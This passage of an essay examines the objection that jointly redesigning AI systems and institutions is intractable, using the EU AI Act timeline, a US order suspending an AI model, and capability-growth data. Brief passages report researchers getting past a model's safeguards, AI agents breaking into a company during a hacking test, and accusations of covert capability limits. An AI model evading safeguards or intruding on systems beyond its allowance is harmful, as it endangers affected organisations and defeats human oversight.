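# The Tractability Objection to Jointly Redesigning AI Systems and Social Institutions

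## What joint redesign proposes and what the objection claims

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, alignment means getting an AI system to act as people want. Most of the work focuses on the system itself. Researchers train a model on human feedback, write instructions for it, test how it behaves and train it again. The usual target is *intent alignment*, in which the system does what its operator (the company running it) or its user intends. Such *model-only alignment* does not change the operator's incentives. For example, a company that profits from keeping people on its app will still profit from doing so even if its AI system does exactly what the company intends.

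Some researchers therefore want to change institutions as well. An institution is a set of formal or informal rules, and whatever enforces them, that shapes how people and organisations act. Firms, markets and governments are the main examples. *Joint redesign*, or co-alignment, means changing AI systems and the institutions around them at about the same time, so that both serve what people value. The *tractability objection* is that institutions change too slowly and are too hard to steer for this to be a sensible aim.

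Several writers have raised the worry behind joint redesign. The forum post *Reverse alignment* summarises an argument by the economist Glen Weyl and others that combining advanced, aligned AI with the wrong institutions would probably make outcomes worse. Casper, in *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, argues that alignment is enough for safety only if systemic effects cause no catastrophe and the people who control AI are reliably benevolent and responsible. He considers both conditions highly uncertain. Neither argument includes a proposal for what to build, and full-stack alignment is the best-known attempt to provide one.

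### Full-stack alignment

The position paper *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the programme. The "stack" consists of the layers between a person and the wider society: the AI system the person uses, the company that runs it, and the markets and public bodies that discipline the company.

Their main example is a recommender system, the software that chooses what a social media user sees next. A user comes to the platform for meaningful connection with other people, but the recommender has only clicks and viewing time, which it treats as engagement. The company, one layer up, tracks daily active users, and the market above it responds to quarterly revenue. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, the public announcement of the programme, adds regulators, who see little more than takedown requests and compliance reports. Each layer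 relies on information from the layer below, and each step loses part of what the user wanted. More obedient software would not help, because the recommender already does what the company wants.

Edelman and colleagues give three reasons why such misfits persist. Incentives at one level distort values at another, as on the platform. Collective goals also become hard to discover or express. In education, for example, political pressure puts the focus on standardised test scores, so policy debate turns to raising them and nobody articulates the shared aim of producing creative or well-rounded citizens. Finally, societies renegotiate their arrangements too slowly, because democratic feedback and regulation operate on "timescales of years or decades" while technology moves rapidly. This last reason is very nearly the tractability objection, except that critics treat the slowness of institutions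 as a reason to doubt that anyone will solve the problem, while proponents treat it as part of what needs solving.

The proposed remedy is a new way to represent values. Economists and AI developers mostly represent what people want as preferences, or rankings of options, which leave out people's reasons. When someone puts career ahead of relationships, the ranking looks the same whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. Developers also use plain text, but an instruction to be helpful doesn't settle whether to give a student the answers to a take-home exam. Edelman and colleagues instead want "thick models of value", which are structured representations that separate values from impulses, addictions and slogans, and that record why a person holds a value and how it connects to others. They compare this structure to a grammar, which constrains how a sentence is built without dictating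 what anyone says. They hope that a recommender, a company and a regulator could all work from the same representation, so that the wish for connection isn't lost between them.

They apply the idea in five areas:

- Value-stewardship agents would be AI assistants that help users work out what they care about, for instance by asking whether "healthy living" means vitality and joy in movement before setting out to improve a set of biomarkers.
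- Normatively competent agents would understand the social norms they work among, so that an AI moderator would not ban members of a minority for reclaiming a slur.
- Win-win negotiators would make commitments to one another in terms of values, and look for agreements that each side could justify to the other.
- A meaning-preserving economy would reward firms for benefit to their customers, perhaps through intermediaries that bargain for large groups of consumers and pay suppliers by outcome.
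- Democratic regulation at AI speed would rely on AI representatives, trained on what their constituents value, to negotiate limits on corporate projects in real time and leave reasons that people could audit.

Stewardship, competence with norms and skill in negotiation are properties of AI agents, so a developer could try to build them without waiting for anyone else. The economic and democratic proposals, however, need suppliers to accept a new kind of contract and governments to share authority with a new kind of representative. A critic who doubts that institutions can change would therefore object mainly to these proposals.

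In a table comparing their approach with its rivals, Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that it is "still mostly theoretical", depends on collaboration across disciplines, and has few existing implementations. Elsewhere they write that people already use thick models in alignment and institution design, and that early research shows the models to be viable. These statements are compatible, but the early research they describe consists mostly of ways to elicit values (including moral graph elicitation, in which a language model interviews people), training studies and game-theoretic models. It does not include a reformed market or agency.

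Their open questions for the institutional areas are also mostly about what a good institution would look like. They ask how to measure flourishing cheaply and in a way that resists manipulation, how scattered consumers could bargain with large AI providers, and how AI representatives could stay legitimate while acting too fast for human oversight. A separate programme document deals with how to get an existing institution to adopt such a design.

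### The strong version and the modest version

That document is a research plan maintained by the Full Stack Alignment Task Force, a group of researchers and policymakers at many organisations. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a small nonprofit, coordinates the work. The plan starts with basic research, moves through expert consensus, targeted policy and flagship projects, and ends with adoption by society at large. It also contains the most demanding statement of the aim, which is that AI systems and institutions must be aligned "more-or-less simultaneously, across all layers of society", because misalignment at any one layer creates pressures that spread to the others.

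This is the *strong version*. It rests on a serious concern that a reform confined to one layer may not last. For example, if a company judges its AI assistant by how much the assistant improves users' lives, but investors still value the company by hours of use, the investors will put pressure on the managers, who will sooner or later put pressure on the engineers.

It is less clear how firmly the programme as a whole holds to the strong version. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, an earlier workshop version of the paper, Lowe, Edelman and colleagues likewise called for co-alignment "at all levels of society". The abstract of the December 2025 paper refers more mildly to the concurrent alignment of AI systems and "the institutions that shape them", and in a footnote Edelman and colleagues define co-alignment as roughly "align at the same time". The research plan is a working document with some of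 its citations still blank, so it would be unfair to judge the whole programme by one sentence of it. Still, Edelman and colleagues write that full-stack alignment would be implausible if only individual agents could be aligned, so on any reading the programme includes some real change in institutions.

The *modest version* is only that some institutional changes should accompany work on models. Someone can hold this view without having heard of thick models of value. A commenter on Casper's essay argues for it by comparing AI to laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. In the commenter's view, one group should invent the most secure containment technology and make it cheap and easy to use. At the same time, a second group should press laboratories to use it, and a third should argue against doing the riskiest research at all. The first group should continue even though some laboratories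 ignore good containment. The commenter objects that Casper writes as though technical and institutional work competed, when safety needs both.

The virus case does not require the layers to change together. A better containment suite is useful in the laboratories that adopt it, even if others do not. The modest version can therefore work when institutions change slowly and unevenly, while the strong version, taken literally, cannot. But proponents cannot simply fall back on the modest version, because the argument about ripples was that uneven change would fail. If one layer can improve while its neighbours stay the same, simultaneous change is unnecessary, but if it cannot, the modest version will also fall short. Which of these is true probably varies from one reform to another.

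### What tractability measures

In ordinary speech, a tractable problem is one that people can do something about. The objection uses a more precise meaning from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework* (importance, tractability and neglectedness), Holden Karnofsky developed the idea around 2013 for GiveWell Labs, a project that looked for good uses of charitable money. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, gave it a mathematical form, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours then adopted to rank the world's problems.

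Tractability, on this definition, is the share of a problem that extra effort solves, divided by the proportional increase in effort:

tractability = (% of the problem solved) ÷ (% increase in resources)

It is one of three factors. Importance is the good done per percentage of the problem solved, and neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that one more person or dollar represents. When the three are multiplied, the percentages cancel and leave the good done per extra person or dollar:

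(good done ÷ % solved) × (% solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar)

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores tractability by the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling direct effort would solve. On its logarithmic scale, a problem scores 8 if doubling effort would solve all of it, 6 if it would solve a tenth, and 4 if it would solve a hundredth. When 80,000 Hours introduced the measure, it explained that a doubling would solve between 10% and 100% of an easy problem but might solve only a further 1% of a slow one.

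Both sides tend to overlook that an institutional reform can score well on this measure even if it is unlikely to succeed. 80,000 Hours scores by expected value, so a one-in-ten chance of solving a whole problem counts the same as a certainty of solving a tenth of it. On this measure, a critic therefore can't object to a reform just because it will probably fail, but has to estimate how likely failure is and how much success would achieve.

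Problems also differ in breadth, and 80,000 Hours warns that narrow ones tend to look more promising than broad ones. Malaria, for example, looks more promising than global health. "Align markets and governments with human values" is an extremely broad problem, while "make this family of models deceive its users less" is narrow. Much of the apparent gap in tractability between them comes from defining one so much more broadly than the other, and would appear in any field where problems were defined that way. A fairer comparison would be between one reform, such as a duty to let outsiders audit AI systems, and one line of research on models.

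Indirect effort weakens the case for joint redesign. Lawyers, regulators, unions, lobbyists and politicians already work on firms and governments for their own reasons, and 80,000 Hours expects new direct effort to achieve less on a problem when many others have already tried the promising approaches. Full-stack alignment would add a few dozen researchers to this much larger group. Its proponents can reply that nobody else has their tools, but their case then depends on those tools.

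Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, argues that people claim extreme differences in tractability too readily. To hold that one cause is a hundred times more tractable than another, a person must believe that the first is unusually tractable, that returns to effort depart sharply from the logarithmic pattern, or that there is no feasible plan for the second. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of effort solves the same share of the problem. If that share is 1%, a full solution takes a hundred doublings, or about 10³⁰ times the present effort. Anyone who gives joint redesign a score that low is close to saying that it has no workable plan, a claim that readers can check against the plan itself.

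The formula also leaves out timing. A reform that takes effect in two years and one that takes effect in twenty score the same if they solve the same share of the problem for the same effort. Contributors to the EA Forum have asked more than once whether urgency should be another factor. It matters for joint redesign because much of the objection is that institutions will change too late. A useful estimate would therefore cover the share of the problem that extra effort would solve *in time*, which requires evidence about speed as well as effort.

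Part of the confusion comes from the word "tractable." When the Task Force claims that its toolkit makes these problems tractable, it means that researchers can at last describe and reason about them properly. When critics call the problems intractable, they mean that effort will not change the institutions. Voting reform could be tractable in the Task Force's sense but not in the critics' if researchers had a better theory of voting that no legislature would adopt.

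Effective altruists had a similar debate about "systemic change" a decade ago. Critics such as the philosophers Amia Srinivasan and Lisa Herzog objected that the movement funded bed nets but took the institutions that produce poverty as given. Berkey (2017), in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, replied that the movement's principles allowed institutional reform, and that whether to pursue it depended on the evidence about what would work. He cautioned that reforms toward a more just world take a great deal of time, especially at the global level and where those who benefit from present injustices will fight them. He argued that less radical reforms deserve more support because they are more achievable and carry fewer risks of unforeseen harm. The strong and modest versions of joint redesign differ in much the same way as these radical and less radical reforms.

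In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Broi instead blames the movement's methods. Its researchers usually assume diminishing returns, meaning that each extra dollar achieves less than the one before because people take the easy opportunities first. If a reform has no effect until its supporters reach a majority and then takes full effect, any measure that assumes diminishing returns will make the early money look wasted. The EA Forum entry acknowledges that the three-factor framework suits problems with diminishing returns, and that William MacAskill and two colleagues have since proposed a more general one that can also handle constant or increasing returns. A low tractability score for an institution may therefore reflect the scorer's assumptions about how change happens.

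### The objection in four premises

No single author seems to have stated the tractability objection to joint redesign from start to finish. It has to be put together from several people's claims, and some of those people support joint redesign. In its fullest form it runs:

1. Institutions change more slowly than AI systems do.
2. Institutions are harder to steer than AI systems are.
3. Joint redesign needs large institutions to change in time, before AI has done the harm that the redesign should prevent.
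4. Effort is scarce, and it should go where it moves outcomes most.

Conclusion: joint redesign overreaches, and the effort it asks for would do more good elsewhere, above all in work on the models.

The claims about speed, control and timing support the forecast that joint redesign will probably fall short of its aim, but not the advice to work on something else. To support that advice, the critic also needs the claim about scarce effort and an estimate of what the same people could achieve by working on models, because a programme that misses most of its goals can still achieve more than the alternative. Berkey notes, for instance, that a collective push for a fully just policy may produce one that only improves on the status quo.

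The proponents state the premise about speed most clearly. The paper has its passage on years or decades, and the Meaning Alignment Institute writes that regulation works over years while AI evolves over weeks or days. Another commenter on Casper's essay disagrees, expecting systems much smarter than people to transform institutions within a few decades and make most of today's institutional difficulties obsolete. That would make the current slowness of institutions a poor guide to the future, but it would also be a reason to postpone institutional reform.

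The premise about control rests partly on the point that institutions contain people who push back, which draws on Berkey's remark about the beneficiaries of injustice. He was writing about global poverty, so the remark applies to AI companies only by analogy, though the analogy is fairly close. The premise also rests on a contrast with software, since a developer can copy a model, run the copy through thousands of tests and adjust it before release, and nobody can do that with a central bank. Casper also stresses that power sits in complex global structures that are hard to overthrow, but he finds this reassuring because it makes a small coalition armed with AI unlikely to take control of the world.

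Only the strong version of joint redesign requires the premise about timing, which the Task Force states explicitly. Someone who holds the modest version can accept everything the critic says about speed and control, and answer that an audit rule or a change in liability law does not require whole markets to change at the same time. The critic must then argue about that particular proposal.

80,000 Hours bases its whole framework on the assumption that effort is scarce, and others apply that assumption directly to institutional work on AI. In *Gradual disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and co-authors argue that people could lose their influence over society step by step even if AI systems never scheme against them. In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter lists several conditions that keep the world safe and suggests that it may be better to work on those directly than to attempt something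 more "systemic". Another doubts that the problem would remain if developers could align individual systems at little extra cost. 80,000 Hours' profile of the same risk, also titled *Gradual disempowerment*, includes both ideas among the reasons for giving it low priority: good solutions may not exist, or advanced AI may help people solve it by default. The organisation still recommends more research because it finds the best interventions unclear.

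Yet limited attention does not by itself support either side. Casper accepts that the AI safety community's attention is limited and thinks too much of it goes to models. He would rather it went to government capacity, transparency and accountability, and disaster preparation, partly because he believes alignment techniques may already be good enough. He and his critics agree that effort should go where it changes outcomes most, but they disagree about how much the next year of work on models would achieve.

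## How to compare the speed of institutional reform with the speed of AI development

The premise that institutions change more slowly than AI systems looks the safest of the objection's four. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, made the best case for it in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He writes that in four years AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He thinks another year or two of such progress would probably bring "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", while Congress can take several years to act. Policymakers have become more willing to act, but he worries that their first steps are at least a year out of step with the technology.

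Amodei grants that governments are often slow for good reason, because they hold grave powers and shouldn't use them hastily. In 2023 and 2024, nobody could tell what form the risks would take, and a law from that time might have created paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, and US states have passed several of them. Only now does it ask for mandatory testing of the most powerful models. So part of the delay went into learning what to regulate, and Congress would have lacked that knowledge if it had acted sooner.

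He also has a commercial interest in the matter. In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui argue that his proposals overlap closely with his company's commercial position. They reason that Anthropic already pays for extensive testing, so a testing mandate would cost it little but would burden start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers. They add that talking about risk shows investors the company's skill at managing it, ahead of a possible stock market listing. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic had filed papers for such a listing after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. His commercial interest doesn't change how slowly Congress moves, since anyone can check how long a law took. His forecast about the next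 year or two of AI deserves more caution, because he sells the product.

### The several speeds of institutional change

"Institution" covers everything from a religion to a supply contract, so a single speed for all of them is not very useful. The economist Oliver Williamson's *The New Institutional Economics* (2000) sorts institutions into four levels by how fast they change and gives a rough time range for each. There are already examples involving AI at most of these levels.

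| Level | What changes | Williamson's range | A case involving AI or online platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddedness | Customs, norms, religion | 100 to 1,000 years | None, as the technology is too young |
| Institutional environment | Constitutions, laws, courts, property rights | 10 to 100 years | The EU's AI Act, with a proposal in 2021 and its last main duties due in 2028 |
| Governance | Contracts and the way organisations run their dealings | 1 to 10 years | Community Notes, the system of user-written corrections that X adopted in 2021 and that Meta and TikTok have since copied |
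| Resource allocation | Prices, quantities, everyday decisions | Continuous | The US order of June 2026 that cut off access to two AI models within hours |

Williamson's ranges are order-of-magnitude estimates. The AI Act will have taken about seven years, less than his minimum for its level, probably because he had in mind the basic rules of a political system, whereas the Act is an ordinary statute. His more useful point is that each level constrains the one below it. For example, an official can decide something in an afternoon only because legislators, perhaps decades earlier, gave the office the power to do so.

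Williamson also allowed for rare moments when a war, an occupation or a financial crisis lets reformers change basic rules quickly. Weyl, Evans and White give a good example in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, though they use it to show that societies can adapt at all. After the Great Depression and two world wars, 44 countries agreed at Bretton Woods on fixed exchange rates and created the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Reformers can prepare a plan in advance, but they can't choose when such a moment will come.

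The proposals in full-stack alignment differ in how quickly they could be adopted. AI representatives that negotiate limits on corporate projects would need new law about who may exercise public authority, so they are among the slow changes. Paying suppliers by outcome requires only new contracts, and a group of firms could start within a few years. A platform's managers could change what its recommender maximises within a week if they wanted to. The premise about speed therefore weighs heavily against the democratic proposals and much less against the commercial ones.

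### The EU AI Act as a slow case

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the later dates, so the reader can count the months from the proposal to each one.

| Date | Step | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply | 45 |
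| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties begins | 63 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI inside products that other safety laws cover | 87 |

Making the law took 39 months, and putting the duties for listed high-risk uses into practice will take another 40. Those duties were originally due in August 2026, and those for products in August 2027. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed both. Its recitals attribute the delay to the late preparation of technical standards, which developers need to know how to comply, and the late creation of supervisory bodies in the member states. The Commission also missed its deadline of 2 February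 2026 for a list of examples to help businesses tell which systems count as high-risk, according to Mondaq's *Europe's AI Rulebook Is Taking Shape, But The Technology Is Not Waiting* (2026).

Even a fairly simple duty, such as naming supervisory authorities, can be slow to carry out. Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name its authorities. After the deadline, ECO's *Portugal is not alone* reported that only seven had appointed a regulator. By 17 June 2026, artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that follows the Act, counted nine states with both required authorities, twelve partway there and six with none. On 9 November 2026, *Ευρώπη* (2026), in the Greek business paper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, drew on Politico's reporting to say that 16 of the 27 states had not met the deadline. The Commission confirmed that six of these, including Austria and Belgium, had chosen no authority,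 and that the other ten had made choices that still needed formal approval.

The figure of 16 is the number of governments that still had not finished fifteen months after August 2025, when about twenty were late on ECO's count. The three counts use somewhat different criteria, so they aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that only a handful of governments completed the task in over a year. Any of these states could readily pass a national law to designate a regulator, and no company had to agree to it.

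Yet the same legislators have also moved faster. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025 and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, a little over eight months later and six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. The approaching date gave everyone a reason to finish. It also helped that most of the amendment postponed duties, which didn't require anyone to build anything.

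One part of the amendment did add a duty by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The News International's *EU updates AI act, rules delay until 2027* links this ban to a scandal in 2025, when users of X had its chatbot Grok produce sexualised images. The ban will take effect about a year after the scandal. The harm was specific, hardly anyone defended it, and legislators could add the ban to a list already in the Act. Few aims of joint redesign have all three advantages.

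A law can also change behaviour earlier or later than its formal dates suggest. Developers of the most advanced models have had to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025, though the European Commission could not enforce this for another year. In the meantime, most of the relevant companies signed a code of practice and began to implement it, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission is describing the success of its own policy, and a signature is weak evidence of changed conduct. Still, companies had reason to prepare. RANE's *Brussels to gain enforcement powers over most capable AI models* (2026) lists the powers the Commission gained in August 2026, which include taking a model off the EU market and fining its developer up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover.

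The measured delay also depends on the starting date. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators wrote most of those rules after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and enforcement began 44 months after that release. That is still slow, but it's a fairer measure of how quickly European institutions responded to chatbots than the 63 months between the proposal and enforcement.

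### The order against Fable 5 as a fast case

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify weaknesses in software. On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

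Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the Commerce Department may have given Anthropic as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. A government had stopped the deployment of a leading model three days after its release, faster than any developer could have retrained it. Weyl, Evans and White open their essay with this episode as a sign that AI is outrunning the institutions around it, but on speed alone it points the other way.

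The government began easing the ban on 26 June, when it approved the return of Mythos 5 to more than a hundred US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable's users regained access the next day, nineteen days after losing it. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had in the meantime trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. By the company's own figures, the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable future models and to provide staff to help test them.

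The speed lowered the quality of the decision. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the company at first received only verbal evidence. When it tested other models, several less capable ones found the same weaknesses, and all of them could reproduce the single attack that Fable had demonstrated. Anthropic has a stake in the matter, but Atlantic Council notes that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. If they are right, officials withdrew a product worldwide because of an ability that anyone could get elsewhere.

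The order's legal basis was also weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreign nationals from everywhere. It is doubtful that someone who types a question and reads the answer has received an "export", since the model never leaves the company's servers. The essay concludes that the order's legal backing "appears novel and uncertain", and a lawsuit on 23 June challenged it on these grounds. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* adds that the government used less process than in the voluntary review scheme the president had ordered ten days earlier.

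An anonymous White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate. If the danger was as serious as officials feared, a clumsy order that evening would have been better than a careful one in September. But because the two sides settled in private, outsiders can't judge the danger, and the next company has no published standard to follow. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before such an order, notice to congressional committees within 48 hours, and expiry after thirty days unless officials present new evidence. Only the written finding would delay an emergency order, probably by hours or days.

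The episode may not count as institutional reform, because officials made no new rule. They used powers that Congress had granted in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, though Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of export controls of this kind. Williamson's levels explain why the decision took only hours, since the legislation behind it was already eight years old. The premise therefore holds for creating powers but is often false when officials use existing ones. A slow reform that gives a regulator authority to act at short notice can make later responses very fast, and Amodei writes that safety advocates spent recent years on measures partly meant to "tee up a fast reaction in the future".

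### How fast AI changes

AI systems change at several speeds too. A developer can alter a model's instructions or the company's policy on its use in hours or days. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports one such reversal a day after the model's launch, after researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage". OpenAI withdrew a faulty GPT-4o update within days in 2025. In June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier in less than three weeks. A new model takes months, and Fable 5 has already had two successors, the latest being Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*).

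The evaluation group METR measures AI capability by the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of a little over four months when models must succeed 80% of the time. At four months per doubling, task length would have grown eightfold in the year between the start of the EU's duties for general-purpose models and the start of the power to enforce them.

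Such figures should be read cautiously because the tasks come mostly from software work with clear goals. METR also warns that its results become unreliable for tasks longer than sixteen hours, a length the best models reached in spring 2026. An eightfold rise in task length does not mean an eightfold rise in harm.

Firms adopt AI far more slowly than its capabilities improve. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026), reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census question. If task length doubled every four months, it would have quadrupled over that period. If firms kept adding six percentage points a year, half of them would be using AI in about 2031. The Census figure includes firms that use AI only a little as well as those that have rebuilt their work around it.

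### Whether slow diffusion gives institutions time

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this slower pace is the more important one to track. They separate four steps: researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and organisations rearrange their work to get the full benefit. The last step, diffusion, took decades with electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing one big steam engine with one big electric motor, and productivity rose only after they redesigned buildings and jobs around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread similarly, especially where mistakes are dangerous and rules or caution slow adoption. Since a technology affects society through its use, they conclude that AI's large effects will also take decades.

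Weyl, Evans and White are far more worried about institutions, but they accept much of the same history. They cite economists who found that general-purpose technologies create broad value only after heavy investment in skills, processes and reorganisation, and they say that societies took decades to adapt to industrialisation and electrification. Amodei unintentionally adds another example in support. A drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulation in the United States or Europe, and he fears that AI-designed drugs will overload the process. If so, AI will change medicine roughly as fast as regulators allow, unless they change their methods first.

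On this view, the objection should compare the speed of institutional reform with how quickly AI's social effects arrive, not with how quickly AI develops. Both the reforms and the social effects take years.

Some uses of AI, however, don't depend on diffusion. A laboratory can use its own models to write code and build their successors without any outside customer. Consumers can also adopt AI without reorganising anything. When the order arrived on 12 June, Anthropic described Fable 5 as already deployed to hundreds of millions of people. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, can also harm organisations whether or not those organisations have adopted them. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability.

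Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that defenders have AI too, and that people decide how much power to give an AI system. They point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have so far helped defenders. That is a good answer for a large software company, but smaller or older institutions may adopt the tools later than attackers do. An attacker may need only a subscription, while a hospital or a water utility has to find money, train staff and replace old equipment first, which is the slow process that their theory describes.

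How much time institutions have therefore depends on how the harm reaches people. Job losses mostly come through firms adopting AI, so there is probably more time to change employment policy than model release dates suggest. A cyberattack or an accident inside a laboratory can happen long before most firms have adopted AI. The misuse of people's attention, the main example in *Full-Stack Alignment*, happens through consumer apps that already have users, so a company that wants to make its assistant harder to put down can do so without waiting for adoption.

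### Testing whether a reform is in time

A reform is in time if

drafting + adoption + implementation < time until the harm reaches scale

with everything counted from the same day. Implementation has to run until people or firms behave differently, so a date on which a rule merely becomes law isn't enough. The right-hand side requires someone to name a particular harm and say what would count as large.

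The AI Act can serve as a test. In a fast case, the harm would come in June 2027 or June 2028, one or two years after Amodei's essay. This is a pessimistic use of his forecast, since he expects powerful AI by then, and it may do good before it does harm. In a slow case, the harm would come in June 2036, which is still early by the standards of Narayanan and Kapoor. The table shows how many months before or after the assumed harm each part of the Act becomes enforceable.

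| Part of the Act | Harm in June 2027 | Harm in June 2028 | Harm in June 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (enforceable August 2026) | 10 months early | 22 months early | almost 10 years early |
| High-risk systems in listed uses (December 2027) | 6 months late | 6 months early | 8½ years early |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (August 2028) | 14 months late | 2 months late | almost 8 years early |

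The rules for general-purpose models pass on all three assumptions. The high-risk duties fail on some, and in two cells they fail only because of the postponement. On the original timetable, the duties for listed uses would have taken effect ten months before a harm in June 2027, and those for products ten months before a harm in June 2028. For a harm in 2036, the postponement hardly matters, and legislators might even use the extra time to write better standards.

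The high-risk rules probably have less margin than these results suggest. National authorities must supervise most of the systems under these rules, and many governments have not finished appointing those authorities. By contrast, the Commission's own AI Office supervises general-purpose models. If the national authorities needed six months after December 2027 to become effective, the duties for listed uses would have no margin left in June 2028.

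The Act also had a long head start. If legislators had begun a similar law in June 2026 and moved at the same pace, it would enter into force in September 2029, and its rules for general-purpose models would become enforceable in September 2031. That would be too late for either of Amodei's dates but well before 2036. A law begun in the same month that moved at the pace of the 2026 amendment would be in force by February 2027, before all three dates. Anyone who proposes a new reform should therefore explain which of these cases it resembles, because the faster pace is plausible for a narrow addition to an existing law but not for a new system of public authority.

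The strong version of joint redesign does badly on this test. Even if reformers work on all the layers in parallel, the programme takes as long as the slowest layer. If one layer consists of social norms, and Williamson's range is even roughly right, the programme would finish after any plausible date for the harm.

A reform that misses the date can still be useful. If a harm would continue for ten years, as when an app wastes its users' time, a rule that arrives six months late can still prevent most of it. For an irreversible harm, such as the release of a dangerous pathogen, the same delay would decide whether the rule prevents it.

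## How to compare control over institutions with control over models

A reform can arrive in time and still do something that nobody intended. The objection's premise about control is that reformers can steer institutions less well than developers can steer AI systems. Five questions, which apply to a ministry as well as to a language model, make this easier to check:

- Can people inspect it and find out why it behaves as it does?
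- Can they copy it and test a change on the copy?
- Can they adjust it in small steps and see what each step does?
- Can they reverse a change that turns out badly?
- Can it resist the people who want to change it?

The comparison depends on whether control means keeping a system to its existing goal or giving it a new one. A central bank may pursue its existing goal very reliably, yet an outsider may find it almost impossible to change that goal. Joint redesign mostly involves new goals, such as getting a platform that now maximises viewing time to serve its users' friendships instead. Evidence that an institution does its present job well therefore only partly supports the claim that it can be redesigned.

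### Why institutions may be harder to align

Douglas's (2025) post on the forum LessWrong, *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*, discusses using AI to help societies reason and coordinate. In it, he remarks that people are "less than perfect" at making institutions corrigible, or open to correction. A commenter took him to mean that people control institutions less well than they control AI systems, and offered four reasons why that might be so. The commenter later admitted to misreading the remark, and Douglas confirmed that he hadn't meant to compare the two. But the four reasons don't depend on what he meant, and they make a clear, short case for the premise.

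Institutions consist partly of human brains, which researchers can't examine the way they can a neural network, where they can read every number and try to trace which ones contributed to an answer. Institutions also include physical things that are hard to copy, which rules out most testing in advance.

Institutions also have no counterpart to gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network. A computer calculates how a tiny change in each of the network's numbers would affect its errors, adjusts every number slightly in the direction that reduces them, and repeats this many thousands of times. The method works because the network's behaviour changes fairly smoothly as the numbers change. Legal rules often lack this smoothness. In France, for example, many duties begin when a firm reaches 50 employees, and an unusual number of firms stop growing at 49.

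Finally, powerful institutions already exist, but nobody has yet built the most powerful AI systems, so AI designers may have more freedom. The commenter adds that this could also make AI the harder case, because people have less experience with it.

Being unable to inspect people's brains matters less than it seems to. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) explains that institutions work by changing incentives. A property right makes theft less attractive than trade without making anyone less greedy. Legislators can therefore expect a fine to reduce pollution without knowing what any factory manager thinks. They can also interview people, read minutes and compel testimony in court. Predicting the size of the response is much harder, because they would need to copy institutions and adjust them in small, smooth steps, which they can't do.

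### The Federal Reserve comparison

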